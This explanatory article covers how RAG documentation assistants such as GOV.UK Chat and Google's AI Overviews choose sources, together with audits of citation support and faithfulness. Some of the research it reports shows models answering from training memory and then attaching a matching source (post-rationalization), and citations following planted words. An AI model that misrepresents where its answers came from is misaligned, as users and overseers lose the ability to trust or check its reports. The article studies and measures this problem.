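# Showing Sources Without Implying Authority in AI Question-Answering Assistants

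## How a documentation assistant answers, and what its user cannot see

A documentation assistant is a chat tool that answers questions from a defined set of documents, such as a product manual or a government website. The user types a question in everyday language and gets a few sentences or a short list, usually with links to some of the documents. Software companies put these tools on their help pages, and governments now run them too. The United Kingdom launched GOV.UK Chat in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. The United States followed in September with America.gov, which pulls information from more than 29,000 official sources (Oberoi, 2026, *The US government now has an AI chatbot*).

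Documentation assistants usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first finds passages relevant to the question and a language model then writes an answer with those passages in its input. A passage is a piece of a document, often the text under one heading. A language model can also answer without documents, from what it learned in training. This model memory may be old or wrong, and it gives the user nothing to check. RAG gives the model current text and lets the assistant add citations. A citation is a link or marker that presents a document as the source of a statement in the answer.

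GOV.UK Chat's method is unusually well documented in public. The Government Digital Service, the part of the UK government that runs GOV.UK, has published blog posts, a public record of the tool, its developers' decision notes and most of the code. Its report *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the fullest account, from a first prototype in July 2023 to the version the team tested in the app in 2025. The team still changes parts of the tool, so some details below may already differ in the live product.

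### Choosing and splitting the documents

Before a user asks a question, the team has already chosen which pages GOV.UK Chat can search. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and the chatbot's search index covers about 100,000 of them, according to the public record, Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025). The launch announcement, Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), puts the figure at 80,000 pages of guidance. A filter removes whole types of document that are likely to contain personal data, and content the team considers unsuitable for a chatbot. Government Digital Service's *Message Queue consumption*, a page for developers, lists further exclusions: withdrawn pages, pages in languages other than English, and page formats the software does not support.

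Staff can print the list of included document types with a single command, which Government Digital Service's *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* describes as useful for colleagues without technical knowledge. Members of the public have only the general statement that the tool uses GOV.UK guidance. If the relevant page is outside the index, the assistant may decline to answer or answer from the next best page, and the user can't tell from either response that a better page exists.

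Whenever an editor publishes or changes a page, the publishing system sends a message and the software updates its copy in the index. The Government Digital Service also documents a way this can fail. After an unexpected error, the software discards the message and does not retry, on the assumption that a developer must first fix the code. Until then, the index could hold wording that the website has already replaced, and only a user who opened the page would notice.

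The software then cuts each page at its headings, which turns 100,000 pages into roughly 700,000 passages. Government Digital Service's *Suitability of using Search API V2 for retrieval* (2025) explains that pages are cut at headings rather than at a fixed length partly so that the assistant can link to the exact section a passage comes from. Each passage also includes the headings above it and a description of its page, which give the model some context for the text.

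*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering* (2026) notes that fragmentation removes context a reader needs to interpret a passage correctly. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) gives two examples. First, when software splits a long section into pieces, a search may return one from the middle and miss the definitions at the start or the conditions at the end. Second, a question about "all types of leave" may need separate sections on annual leave, sick leave and home leave, which a search for neighbouring passages does not bring together. Someone who reads the whole page comes across the definitions and exceptions without looking for them, but an assistant's user sees them only if the search selects them and the model keeps them in its answer.

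### Searching and ranking

The software first scans the question for personal data such as phone numbers, and a language model checks whether the user is trying to trick the system. A language model then sorts the question by intent. Greetings, requests for personal advice and questions about published guidance each get a different kind of response, and an ambiguous question may get a request for clarification. Earlier messages in the chat also affect how the system interprets a new one. *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the official help page, recommends clearing the chat before changing the subject because this makes answers more accurate. The user does not see how the system has interpreted the question, whereas in an ordinary search box the query is the user's own words, which stay on the screen.

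The software then searches by meaning rather than by matching words. An embedding model, Amazon's Titan, turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question into a list too and picks the passages whose lists are closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow in space. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

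This helps people who do not know the official term for what they need. But a nearest-neighbour search with no minimum score returns a fixed number of the closest passages, even if none of them answers the question.

Closeness in meaning is also a poor guide to which of two similar texts is in force. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are almost equally similar to a question about the policy. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) found a case in the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library, where one component gained a setting called "bias" in version 2.1. When they asked about that setting in version 2.0, a standard search ranked the correct page, the one for 2.0, last of seven. The pages for later versions resembled the question more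 because they discuss the setting, which the 2.0 page does not mention.

The remedy is to search only the pages for the user's version, rather than treat the version as one more hint in the text. On 869 questions about open-source software, the system that Stuhlmann and colleagues built reached up to 94.4% accuracy and beat a standard search by 27 to 54 percentage points, depending on the language model. Much of the gain came from restricting the search to the right version. GOV.UK Chat removes withdrawn pages from its index, which eliminates one source of the problem. The problem is more likely with product manuals because companies often keep pages for old releases online for customers who still use them.

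After the search, GOV.UK Chat reorders the results. The team reviewed every type of document on GOV.UK and, with content design specialists, gave each type a weight so that more current and more relevant material ranks higher. This is an editorial judgement about which documents count most, and probably a sensible one, but the person asking never sees it. Search engines also hide their ranking rules, but they show the lower-ranked results with titles and addresses and let the reader choose, whereas in a chat answer that choice has already been made. Someone looking for a retention period in a list of search results would see two pages with different version numbers and have a reason to pause.

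### Writing, linking and filtering

The software gives the language model the selected passages, the user's question and standing instructions. The instructions tell the model to base its answer only on GOV.UK guidance and to disregard what it learned in training. This makes statements from the model's memory less likely but does not rule them out, and the help page warns users that the tool can still produce false information. Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the program code is public but the instructions are not, because tests showed that publishing them would help an attacker make the system misbehave.

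At this step, a model writes the answer from pages that officials wrote, and it may merge sentences from several pages. This merging is much of the tool's appeal, and it is why users in the first pilot found the tool a better starting point than searching or browsing. But users can't see where the text was merged. The model can change a "must" on the page to a "should" in the answer, or combine rules for two different groups of people in one sentence, and the answer will read just as smoothly.

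GOV.UK Chat gives links with every answer. Government Digital Service's *govuk-chat*, the guide to the program code, defines a "source" as a reference to a passage "used as the supporting content for an Answer". The model itself produces the list of sources along with the answer. According to Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the list began as a way for the team to see which pages the system had judged relevant, and it stayed because test users followed the links when they wanted more detail or reassurance. In the design of that time, the links appeared under the label "check this answer". They gave users a way to check answers that a plain chatbot does not offer, but users still had to compare the pages with the answer themselves.

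The last step is a filter, which Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes as a further call to a language model that checks the finished answer against rules prohibiting content such as personal data, advice on illegal acts and political rhetoric. None of these examples involves comparing the answer with its sources. The software records by number which rules an answer broke, but for the first public pilot the team chose a single general message for every blocked answer, according to Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024). The team also flagged the risk that the filter would stop acceptable answers. A user who received the message could not tell what was wrong with the answer, or whether the filter had made a mistake.

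### The questions a user needs answered

Łajewska and Balog (2026) write in *Trust Me on This* that users of RAG systems see only the final output, with no sign if the search was incomplete or the system had little basis for its answer. In their experiment, they treated the origin of an answer, the link between each statement and a source, and the coverage of the topic as separate things to explain. The Government Digital Service draws similar distinctions in its internal tests, giving each answer separate scores, which the user does not see, for whether it sticks to the retrieved pages, whether it is accurate and whether it is complete.

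Seven questions follow from the losses along the way:

- Which documents could the software search? A general label such as "official guidance" does not settle whether the page that matters was among them.
- Which documents did the system use for this answer? The links are its reply to this question, and the reply can be wrong.
- Do the cited pages contain what the answer claims? This relation is support: it holds when a cited passage, read on its own, makes the same claim as the statement in the answer.
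- What did the answer leave out? Coverage is how far an answer includes the conditions, exceptions and parts of the question that matter to the person asking.
- How current are the documents? A web page often shows a date or a version number, and a summary of it usually does not.
- Who stands behind the answer? An organisation approved the pages. No person approved the sentences in the chat before they appeared. In the public record of GOV.UK Chat, the entry under "Human review" describes only the user, who can see the source pages and should check them.
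- How likely is the answer to be wrong? GOV.UK Chat meets this with an introductory screen, which Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes as a reminder that AI can make mistakes. The warning is the same for every answer, good or bad.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a company sells an online database and runs an assistant that answers questions from its manual. The manual's current page on deletion gives a retention period of 30 days for deleted records, or 7 days for customers on the Basic plan. A page for an old version of the product gives 14 days. A billing page covers invoices and prices but not deleted records. A customer asks how long the company keeps deleted records, and the assistant might give any of four answers.

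| Answer | Page it cites | Relation between the two |
|---|---|---|
| "30 days" | Current page | Supported, but omits the Basic plan's 7 days |
| "14 days" | Old-version page | Supported, but outdated |
| "30 days" | Billing page | Unsupported by its link |
| "30 days, and support staff can restore them" | Current page | First half supported, second half not |

A customer on the Basic plan who believes the first answer and comes back on day ten will find the record gone. The link would have prevented this only if the customer had kept reading after finding "30 days" on the page, which matches the answer. The software could have separated the detail about the Basic plan from the rest when it split the page, if that plan had its own heading, or the model could have left it out when it shortened the text.

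The "14 days" answer passes the most obvious test, because anyone who clicks the link finds the same number. But a customer on a full plan who relied on it would give up on day fifteen, with half the retention period left. Search by meaning is prone to this kind of error when old and new pages are in the same index.

When the answer cites the billing page, "30 days" is still true, and a customer on a full plan comes to no harm by believing it. A customer who checks the source fares worse than one who doesn't, because they find nothing about the 30 days on a page about invoices and may well discard a right answer. The answer looks the same whether the model read the current page and attached the wrong link or produced the number from model memory.

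The promise about support staff may also be true, since many companies can restore deleted data, but nothing on the cited page confirms it. The single link at the end of the sentence appears to cover both claims, so the supported claim makes the unsupported one seem somewhat more credible. Łajewska and Balog note that generated answers often contain unsupported claims or incorrect citations.

### Trusting less and judging better

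A user can accept such answers when they are wrong, which is over-reliance, or reject them when they are right, which is under-reliance. Reliance is appropriate when both mistakes are rare.

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers and 90 are right. One user accepts them all. A second has heard that AI makes mistakes and rejects 20 at random. A third opens the links and rejects 12 answers, 9 of which are wrong.

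| User | Right, accepted | Right, rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong, accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Rejects a random fifth | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Checks, then rejects 12 | 87 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

The second user has discarded about 18 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones. Of the 80 answers this user still accepts, 8 are wrong. That is one in ten, the same proportion as before, so lower trust has not made the accepted answers more reliable. The third user rejects fewer answers than the second but avoids far more errors, because the third user's rejections depend on something that distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

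Blanket suspicion can still make sense when errors are very harmful. In this case, rejecting answers at random discards nine right ones for every wrong one, so it is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer does more than nine times the damage of needlessly rejecting a right one. But if the damage is that large, rejecting every answer and reading the manual would be better than rejecting only a fifth.

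Ninety in a hundred is close to a real figure. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 90% accuracy across all topics, up from 76% in the earliest benchmark. The assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published content, and answers marked inaccurate often dealt with only some parts of the question. The remaining tenth therefore includes many cases like the missing Basic plan exception. These are hard to catch by glancing at the linked page, because the sentence the user looks for is there.

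Measures against over-reliance can also make people reject good advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered once alone and again after seeing a language model's advice, which was sometimes good and sometimes bad. One group saw the advice with a standing disclaimer, another saw it with uncertain words highlighted, a third received hints instead of a direct answer, and a control group saw plain advice. The measures reduced over-reliance, but mostly by making people use the advice less overall, even when it was good. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Participants had no documents to consult, so the study cannot show how much a link would have helped them. It does show that a fall in trust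 alone is weak evidence that a design works. Bo and colleagues could distinguish better judgment from general distrust only because they counted both the good advice people rejected and the bad advice they followed.

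## Whether the cited page says what the answer says

A citation lets the reader compare a statement in the answer with the cited passage. Two people who compare them casually will disagree about close cases, so anyone auditing AI answers needs a rule. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes one called "attributable to identified sources".

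### The "according to" test

A cited passage supports a statement if an ordinary reader would agree with the sentence "According to this passage, [statement]."

Before the reader compares a statement with its source, the system must have presented specific passages along with it, so a statement with no citation fails automatically. The statement must also make sense to someone who has followed the conversation. Chat answers are full of pronouns and fragments, so the reader expands the statement into a sentence that stands alone. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25, and the reader compares the source with the full version, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out.

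This matters for documentation assistants because a short reply takes most of its content from the question. Suppose a customer of the invented database company asks, "Can I get a deleted record back myself?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, within 30 days." In full, the answer is that customers can restore deleted records themselves within 30 days. The manual page might state only that the company erases deleted records after 30 days. That page contains the same number, but it does not support the answer because it does not say that customers can restore records themselves.

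The passage does not have to contain the statement word for word. In one example from Rashkin and colleagues, the Wikipedia paragraph does not give Harrison's age, but the reader can work it out from his birth date and the album's release date. In a harder example, the source lists the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films and the statement gives the total, 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that the trilogy consists of those three films and assume that all three times refer to the cinema versions. People with different background knowledge may disagree about cases like this, so Rashkin and colleagues gave each example to five annotators and reported the majority view.

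The rule requires every part of the statement to follow from the passage. Annotators had to reject statements that were misleading, lacked important context or changed even small details.

That makes the "30 days" answer from the invented example, which leaves out the Basic plan's 7 days, a borderline case. A lenient reader would accept "According to this page, the company keeps deleted records for 30 days." A reader who followed the annotators' instructions would probably reject it if the customer might be on the Basic plan, because the missing exception changes the sentence's meaning for that customer. An audit that splits answers into single facts will usually pass the statement, so the omission will show up only in a separate measure of coverage.

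### Support and truth

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is true. They take the source as given and leave its quality to other measures. A source can therefore support a false statement or fail to support a true one. The table shows this for a customer on a full plan, whose real retention period is 30 days.

| | The cited page supports it | The cited page does not support it |
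|---|---|---|
| **True** | "30 days", citing the current deletion page | "30 days", citing the billing page |
| **False** | "14 days", citing the page for an old version | "60 days", citing the current deletion page |

A perfect check of whether the cited page supports the answer would flag the 60-day answer and the correct answer with the billing link, but it would pass the outdated 14-day answer. An editor can correct or remove an outdated page, but editing won't help much when the page is right and the model misstates it.

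Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results, have made mistakes of this second kind. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that one overview named the Neuse River when asked which river lies west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, although the tourism website it linked to gave the correct answer, the Little River. Another overview claimed there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the website that lists him as a member.

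Sources can also disagree with each other. An overview gave the Bob Marley Museum's opening year as 1987 instead of 1986, after drawing on a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information. When several links follow one statement, one may support it while another contradicts it, and auditors have to decide in advance how to count that.

### Citation recall and citation precision

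Most answers contain several statements and several links, so an audit also needs a score for the whole answer. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they accompany. Low recall means that readers can't confirm many of the statements from the citations given, while low precision means that the links they click will often lead to pages that don't help.

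Suppose a customer asks the database company's assistant how to restore a deleted record, and the answer contains five statements.

| Statement | Pages cited | What those pages contain | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "On a full plan you have 30 days." | Deletion page | The same period | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| "Use the recycle bin or the command line." | Recycle bin page, command line page | One method each | Yes, together | 2 of 2 |
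| "Attachments come back with the record." | Attachments page, billing page | Only the attachments page confirms it | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| "The record keeps its creation date." | Deletion page | Nothing about creation dates | No | 0 of 1 |
| "Restoring a record is free." | None | | No | None to count |

Three of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 60%. Four of the six citations count, so citation precision is 67%.

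The statement about the recycle bin and the command line needs a special rule because each cited page supports only half of it. Liu and colleagues count a partly supporting page if the cited pages together support the whole statement but none does so alone. If the command line page described both methods, the recycle bin page would no longer count and precision would fall to three in six.

It is easy to raise either score by letting the other fall. An assistant that linked to every page of the manual after every sentence would have high recall and very low precision, while one that kept only the link in the top row would have 100% precision and 20% recall. Liu and colleagues therefore also define a combined score, F1, which is twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum. The answer above has an F1 of 63%.

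They require support for every sentence about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exempt only things like questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself. They also treat a whole sentence as one statement, which makes the scores somewhat coarse. A sentence with two claims fails if either lacks support, and it is often unclear whether a link at the end of a sentence applies to both. They left dividing sentences more finely to later work.

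Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in early 2023 and had people judge the responses. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Responses that looked more helpful tended to have less accurate citations, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying text closely from a page kept citations accurate but made the sentences less relevant to the question.

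These numbers are now out of date. So are the results in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), for which the Tow Center tested eight AI search engines in March 2025 and judged all of them bad at citing news. The definitions of recall and precision are still useful for reading newer audits, which replace most of the human judges with software.

### An audit of 98,020 claims

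In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They took the searches from Google's list of trends in 19 categories, including sport and health, and used a fresh browser each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results. Google showed an AI Overview for 7,583 of the searches, or 13.7%. For searches phrased as questions, the rate was 64.7%.

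A language model split each overview into single claims and rewrote each one to make sense alone, much like the expansion step in the "according to" test. The same model then compared each claim with the text of all the pages the overview cited and gave it one of five labels. This worked for 7,491 overviews containing 98,020 claims.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
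| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page addresses the claim | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues count claims with any of the last three labels as unsupported, 11.0% in total. This includes 4.1% of claims with a contradiction or a conflict and 7.0% that the retrievable text didn't address. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but the cited text said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another stated that Coachella festival tickets were available on the ticketing site AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. That claim may well be true, but the reader can't confirm it from the links.

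The 11% rate depends on several choices that shift it in different directions. A claim passed if any cited page supported it, and a typical overview cited eight pages, so a claim could pass even with the wrong link beside it. The audit therefore measures something close to recall. The "Vague" label was also applied leniently. One claim with that label gave an expected finishing time for the 2026 Oscars, but the cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony. Rashkin and colleagues' annotators would probably have rejected it. Counting every "Vague" claim as unsupported would raise the rate to 15.4%.

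However, the software did not read pages on social and video platforms such as Facebook and YouTube, which made up about 14% of the links, so it would have counted a claim that only a video supported as unsupported. Xu and colleagues calculated a lower limit of about 5.3% for the rate by assuming that these pages supported every incorrect or omitted claim in the overviews that cited them. Even under that assumption, which is surely too generous, thousands of claims still count as unsupported.

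Some claims also lacked support because the cited page had changed. In the climate category, only 48% of claims had support, mostly because people were asking about the weather. The software fetched the cited forecasts hours or days later, when the temperatures on the page were different. The overview may have been right when Google produced it. Someone checking answers against a product manual would have the same problem if an editor revised a page between the answer and the check.

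Two annotators checked the software's work by hand. In 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the software had missed 273 facts, so about one in six facts was never tested. The annotators also checked 100 of the labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. Neither error was a supported claim wrongly flagged. This is good evidence that the flagged claims were real failures on the text available, but weaker evidence about the claims that passed, because the annotators checked only 20 of the roughly 83,000 labelled "Clear".

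The audit also found that the quality of a source was largely independent of whether it supported the claim citing it. Xu and colleagues rated websites on a credibility scale from 0 to 1. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for everything on the first page of search results, although this advantage shrank or reversed when they considered only the top few results. A documentation assistant that cites only official pages has therefore dealt with source quality, but its operator can't assume that the answers match those pages.

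Checking one answer does not verify the next, even when the question is the same. When the same search produced an overview on two successive occasions on different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the set of links in 0.24%. A colleague who types the same question may therefore get different claims and sources from the ones a user has verified.

### Right answers with missing support

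Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the claims were true. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, tested both whether Google's overviews were true and whether the cited pages supported them. The test covered 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Oumi ran it in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model produced the overviews, and again in February 2026, after the change to Gemini 3.

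The accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% in October to 91% in February. But The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) reports that the share of correct answers that were "ungrounded", meaning that the linked websites did not completely support them, rose from 37% to 56% over the same period. On these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (63% of 85%) to about 40% (44% of 91%).

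Oumi's own account, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), gives a slightly different basis for these percentages. It breaks down the results for 158 questions on which Oumi could compare both versions.

| Result on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |

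Each column adds up to 100%, so 37% and 56% are shares of all the answers, including the incorrect ones. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. Answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%, or from about 82 answers to about 60. This is close to the newspaper version but comes from far fewer questions. In Oumi's larger sample of 1,609 answers from Gemini 3 alone, 39% were both correct and fully supported.

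Oumi judged correctness only on the question asked, but it counted an overview as "ungrounded" if any claim in it lacked support. Suppose someone asks when a museum opened. An overview that gives the right year with a good source, then adds an unsupported remark about the founder, counts as correct and ungrounded. The share of answers whose main point lacked support could therefore be a good deal lower than 56%.

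Oumi also compared claims with less text than Xu and colleagues did. Links in AI Overviews often point to a specific fragment of a page, and Oumi used only overviews whose links were all of this kind. Its software checked only those fragments for support, so text elsewhere on the page might have changed the verdict. Webb acknowledges that Google's model may use other parts of the page, or pages that the overview does not cite. Whether an answer came from the cited page is a separate question from whether the page supports it.

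According to The Decoder, Google spokesperson Ned Adriance rejected the findings, saying the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. The questions are also harder than average, since OpenAI chose ones that at least one AI model had got wrong. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter as many questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about 3%.

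The complaint about wrong answers in SimpleQA affects the accuracy figures more than the support figures. An error in the answer key can cause a right answer to be marked wrong, but it can't change whether a linked passage contains a claim. The complaint about unusual questions is more serious, because obscure facts may have thinner sources, and an audit of everyday searches might find better support. It does less to explain the fall between versions, since both were tested on the same questions. But that fall is based on 158 questions, and AI Overviews can give different answers to identical searches made seconds apart, so some of it could be chance.

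Critics also objected to using one language model to judge another. Oumi used GPT-5 to judge correctness and its own model, HallOumi++, to judge support. People then checked 25 accurate overviews by hand and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small, and Oumi has a commercial interest in showing that its checker works.

The Star reports that in Google's tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone, and that Google considers AI Overviews more accurate because they draw on search results first. But searching can help a model give the right answer without ensuring that a source passage supports every sentence in it.

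### How 11% and 56% can both be right

Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support. Oumi's headline figure of 56% is the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim, rather than a share of claims.

Suppose each claim in a seven-claim answer has an 11% chance of lacking support, independent of the others. The chance that all seven are supported is 0.89^7, or about 0.44. So about 56% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported claim, even though 89% of the claims are supported.

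The neat match comes from choosing seven. Neither audit's answers averaged seven claims, and the two reached similar results by different routes.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Difficult factual questions |
| Average claims per answer | 12.9 | About 3 |
| Text compared | Full text of cited pages, except social media | Linked fragments only |
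| Claims without support | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported claim | 58% | 57% of correct answers |

The two audits have almost the same answer-level rates, 58% and 57%, but their claim-level rates differ by a factor of three. Xu and colleagues examined long answers in which a small share of claims failed, while Oumi examined short answers in which a large share failed. Part of this difference is probably due to the different questions and to Oumi's decision to read only the linked fragments. The answer-level agreement is mostly a coincidence and shouldn't count as one audit confirming the other.

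Unsupported claims also tend to cluster in the same answers. If claims failed independently, an answer with 12.9 claims and an 11% failure rate would contain at least one unsupported claim about 78% of the time. The actual figure was 58%, though part of the gap arises because answers vary in length. Of the 7,491 overviews, 3,141 had no unsupported claims, while in 205 more than half of the claims lacked support. A user who finds one unsupported claim therefore has some reason to be more suspicious of the rest of that answer.

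Which rate matters depends on what the person wants. Someone who needs a single fact cares about the chance that it lacks support, but someone following a procedure needs every step to be right. If each step in a ten-step installation guide had a 2% chance of lacking support, and the steps failed independently, about 18% of the guides would contain at least one unsupported step. The operator could still truthfully report that 98% of its assistant's statements match the manual.

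### What carries over to documentation assistants

All of these audits examined web search, and their percentages may not apply to an assistant that answers from a product manual or a government website. Such an assistant usually doesn't draw on social media posts, and it is less likely to be asked about current weather or recent football results. Its cited pages should therefore support its answers more often, or at least make support easier to measure. But manuals and official guidance contain many rules that differ by plan, version or type of applicant, so a model has many chances to attach the right number to the wrong group.

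Matching words will not catch that kind of mistake. If the database company's assistant swapped the two limits, answering that Basic customers have 30 days and full-plan customers have 7, the cited page would still contain both numbers and both groups. Xu and colleagues explicitly warned their checker about swapped values and told it not to pass a claim just because the same numbers appear on the page. A person who skims a page for "30 days" needs the same warning.

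Accuracy figures also don't show whether the cited pages support the answers. GOV.UK Chat's 90% score measures accuracy, and in Oumi's test, accuracy rose while support from the cited pages fell. The Government Digital Service separately scores whether answers stick to the retrieved pages, which is closer to what a user needs to know before relying on the links.

The company or department that runs a documentation assistant can measure support better than an outside auditor can. Webb had to guess which text Google's model had received, and Xu and colleagues sometimes compared an answer with a page that had since changed. An operator can save each answer with the exact passages the model received and compare the two later, even if an editor has revised the page. It can also compare the answer with the current page, which is what a user who clicks the link will see.

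## Whether the cited page is where the answer came from

A page can support a statement that the model did not take from it. Suppose the database company's assistant answers "30 days" and links to the current deletion page, which gives the same period. The model may have read the number there, or it may have learned it in training from an old copy of the manual and attached the page because it matched. The answer looks the same in both cases, and either way it passes a check that the page supports it.

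Suppose a company's page gives a period of 30 days, and an assistant cites the page when it gives the same figure. The company then changes the period to 45 days and edits the page. An assistant that takes its answer from the page will now give 45 days, while one that answers from model memory will still give 30 and link to a page that contradicts it. In the second case, the page wasn't the source before the edit either, but nobody could have known that by comparing the page with the answer, because both gave 30 days.

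### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation. The cited document must be among those the search retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that fits. In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany. One document names Berlin as the capital and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answers from memory and cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it cites the second, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

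A reader can't tell from an answer's text what caused the model to give it, so testing this means changing the input and running the model again. Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from their definition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or fall back on other evidence. If someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

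### Three ways to attach a citation

In the simplest method, the model writes the citations itself while generating the answer, as GOV.UK Chat's model does with its list of sources. The software can reject any citation that doesn't point to a passage the model received, but it can't guarantee that the model used the passage, because the model predicts citation markers just as it predicts any other text.

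To find out what drives that prediction, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as the capital of Uganda, with either a helpful or an irrelevant one-sentence document. They copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more likely to open a citation bracket. That likelihood depended heavily on whether the same name, "Uganda", appeared in both the document and the question. The internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most decisive parts, as it should be if the model cites a page because the answer came from there. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering. They studied one model and mostly one-fact questions, so other models may work differently.

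Another method adds the citations after the model has finished. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) uses a version of this method for comparison. Software splits the answer and the documents into sentences, then finds the document sentences that best match each sentence of the answer. The research tool described in *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) similarly matches claims in a finished answer to claims and evidence in scientific papers. Good matching gives the reader a passage that supports the statement. But the software compares passages only with the finished answer, so it would return the same link whether or not the model had read the passage. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design.

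A system can also extract quotations first and build the answer around them. If ordinary software copies the quotations from the page, the reader can be sure they appear there, and they will change when an editor changes the page. The model may still have picked a quotation because it matched what the model learned in training, but that matters less when the reader sees the page's own words. The weak point is the text between the quotations, where a model that has correctly quoted "30 days" can still add from its training that support staff can restore the records. The quotation may also stop just before the sentence about the Basic plan.

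### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested the first method on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They used questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with answers in Wikipedia, and gave the model five passages for each. After the model answered, they added a short phrase it had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so a model that cites the altered document is probably matching words.

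| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure is how often a trap succeeded in the kind of document where it worked best, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

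Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control run without the planted words. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who plays the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

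The citation moved to the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims in two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a set based on other web pages, so a single figure is a poor guide to how a model will behave on a particular manual. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully, though the study could have missed a change of less than about seven percentage points.

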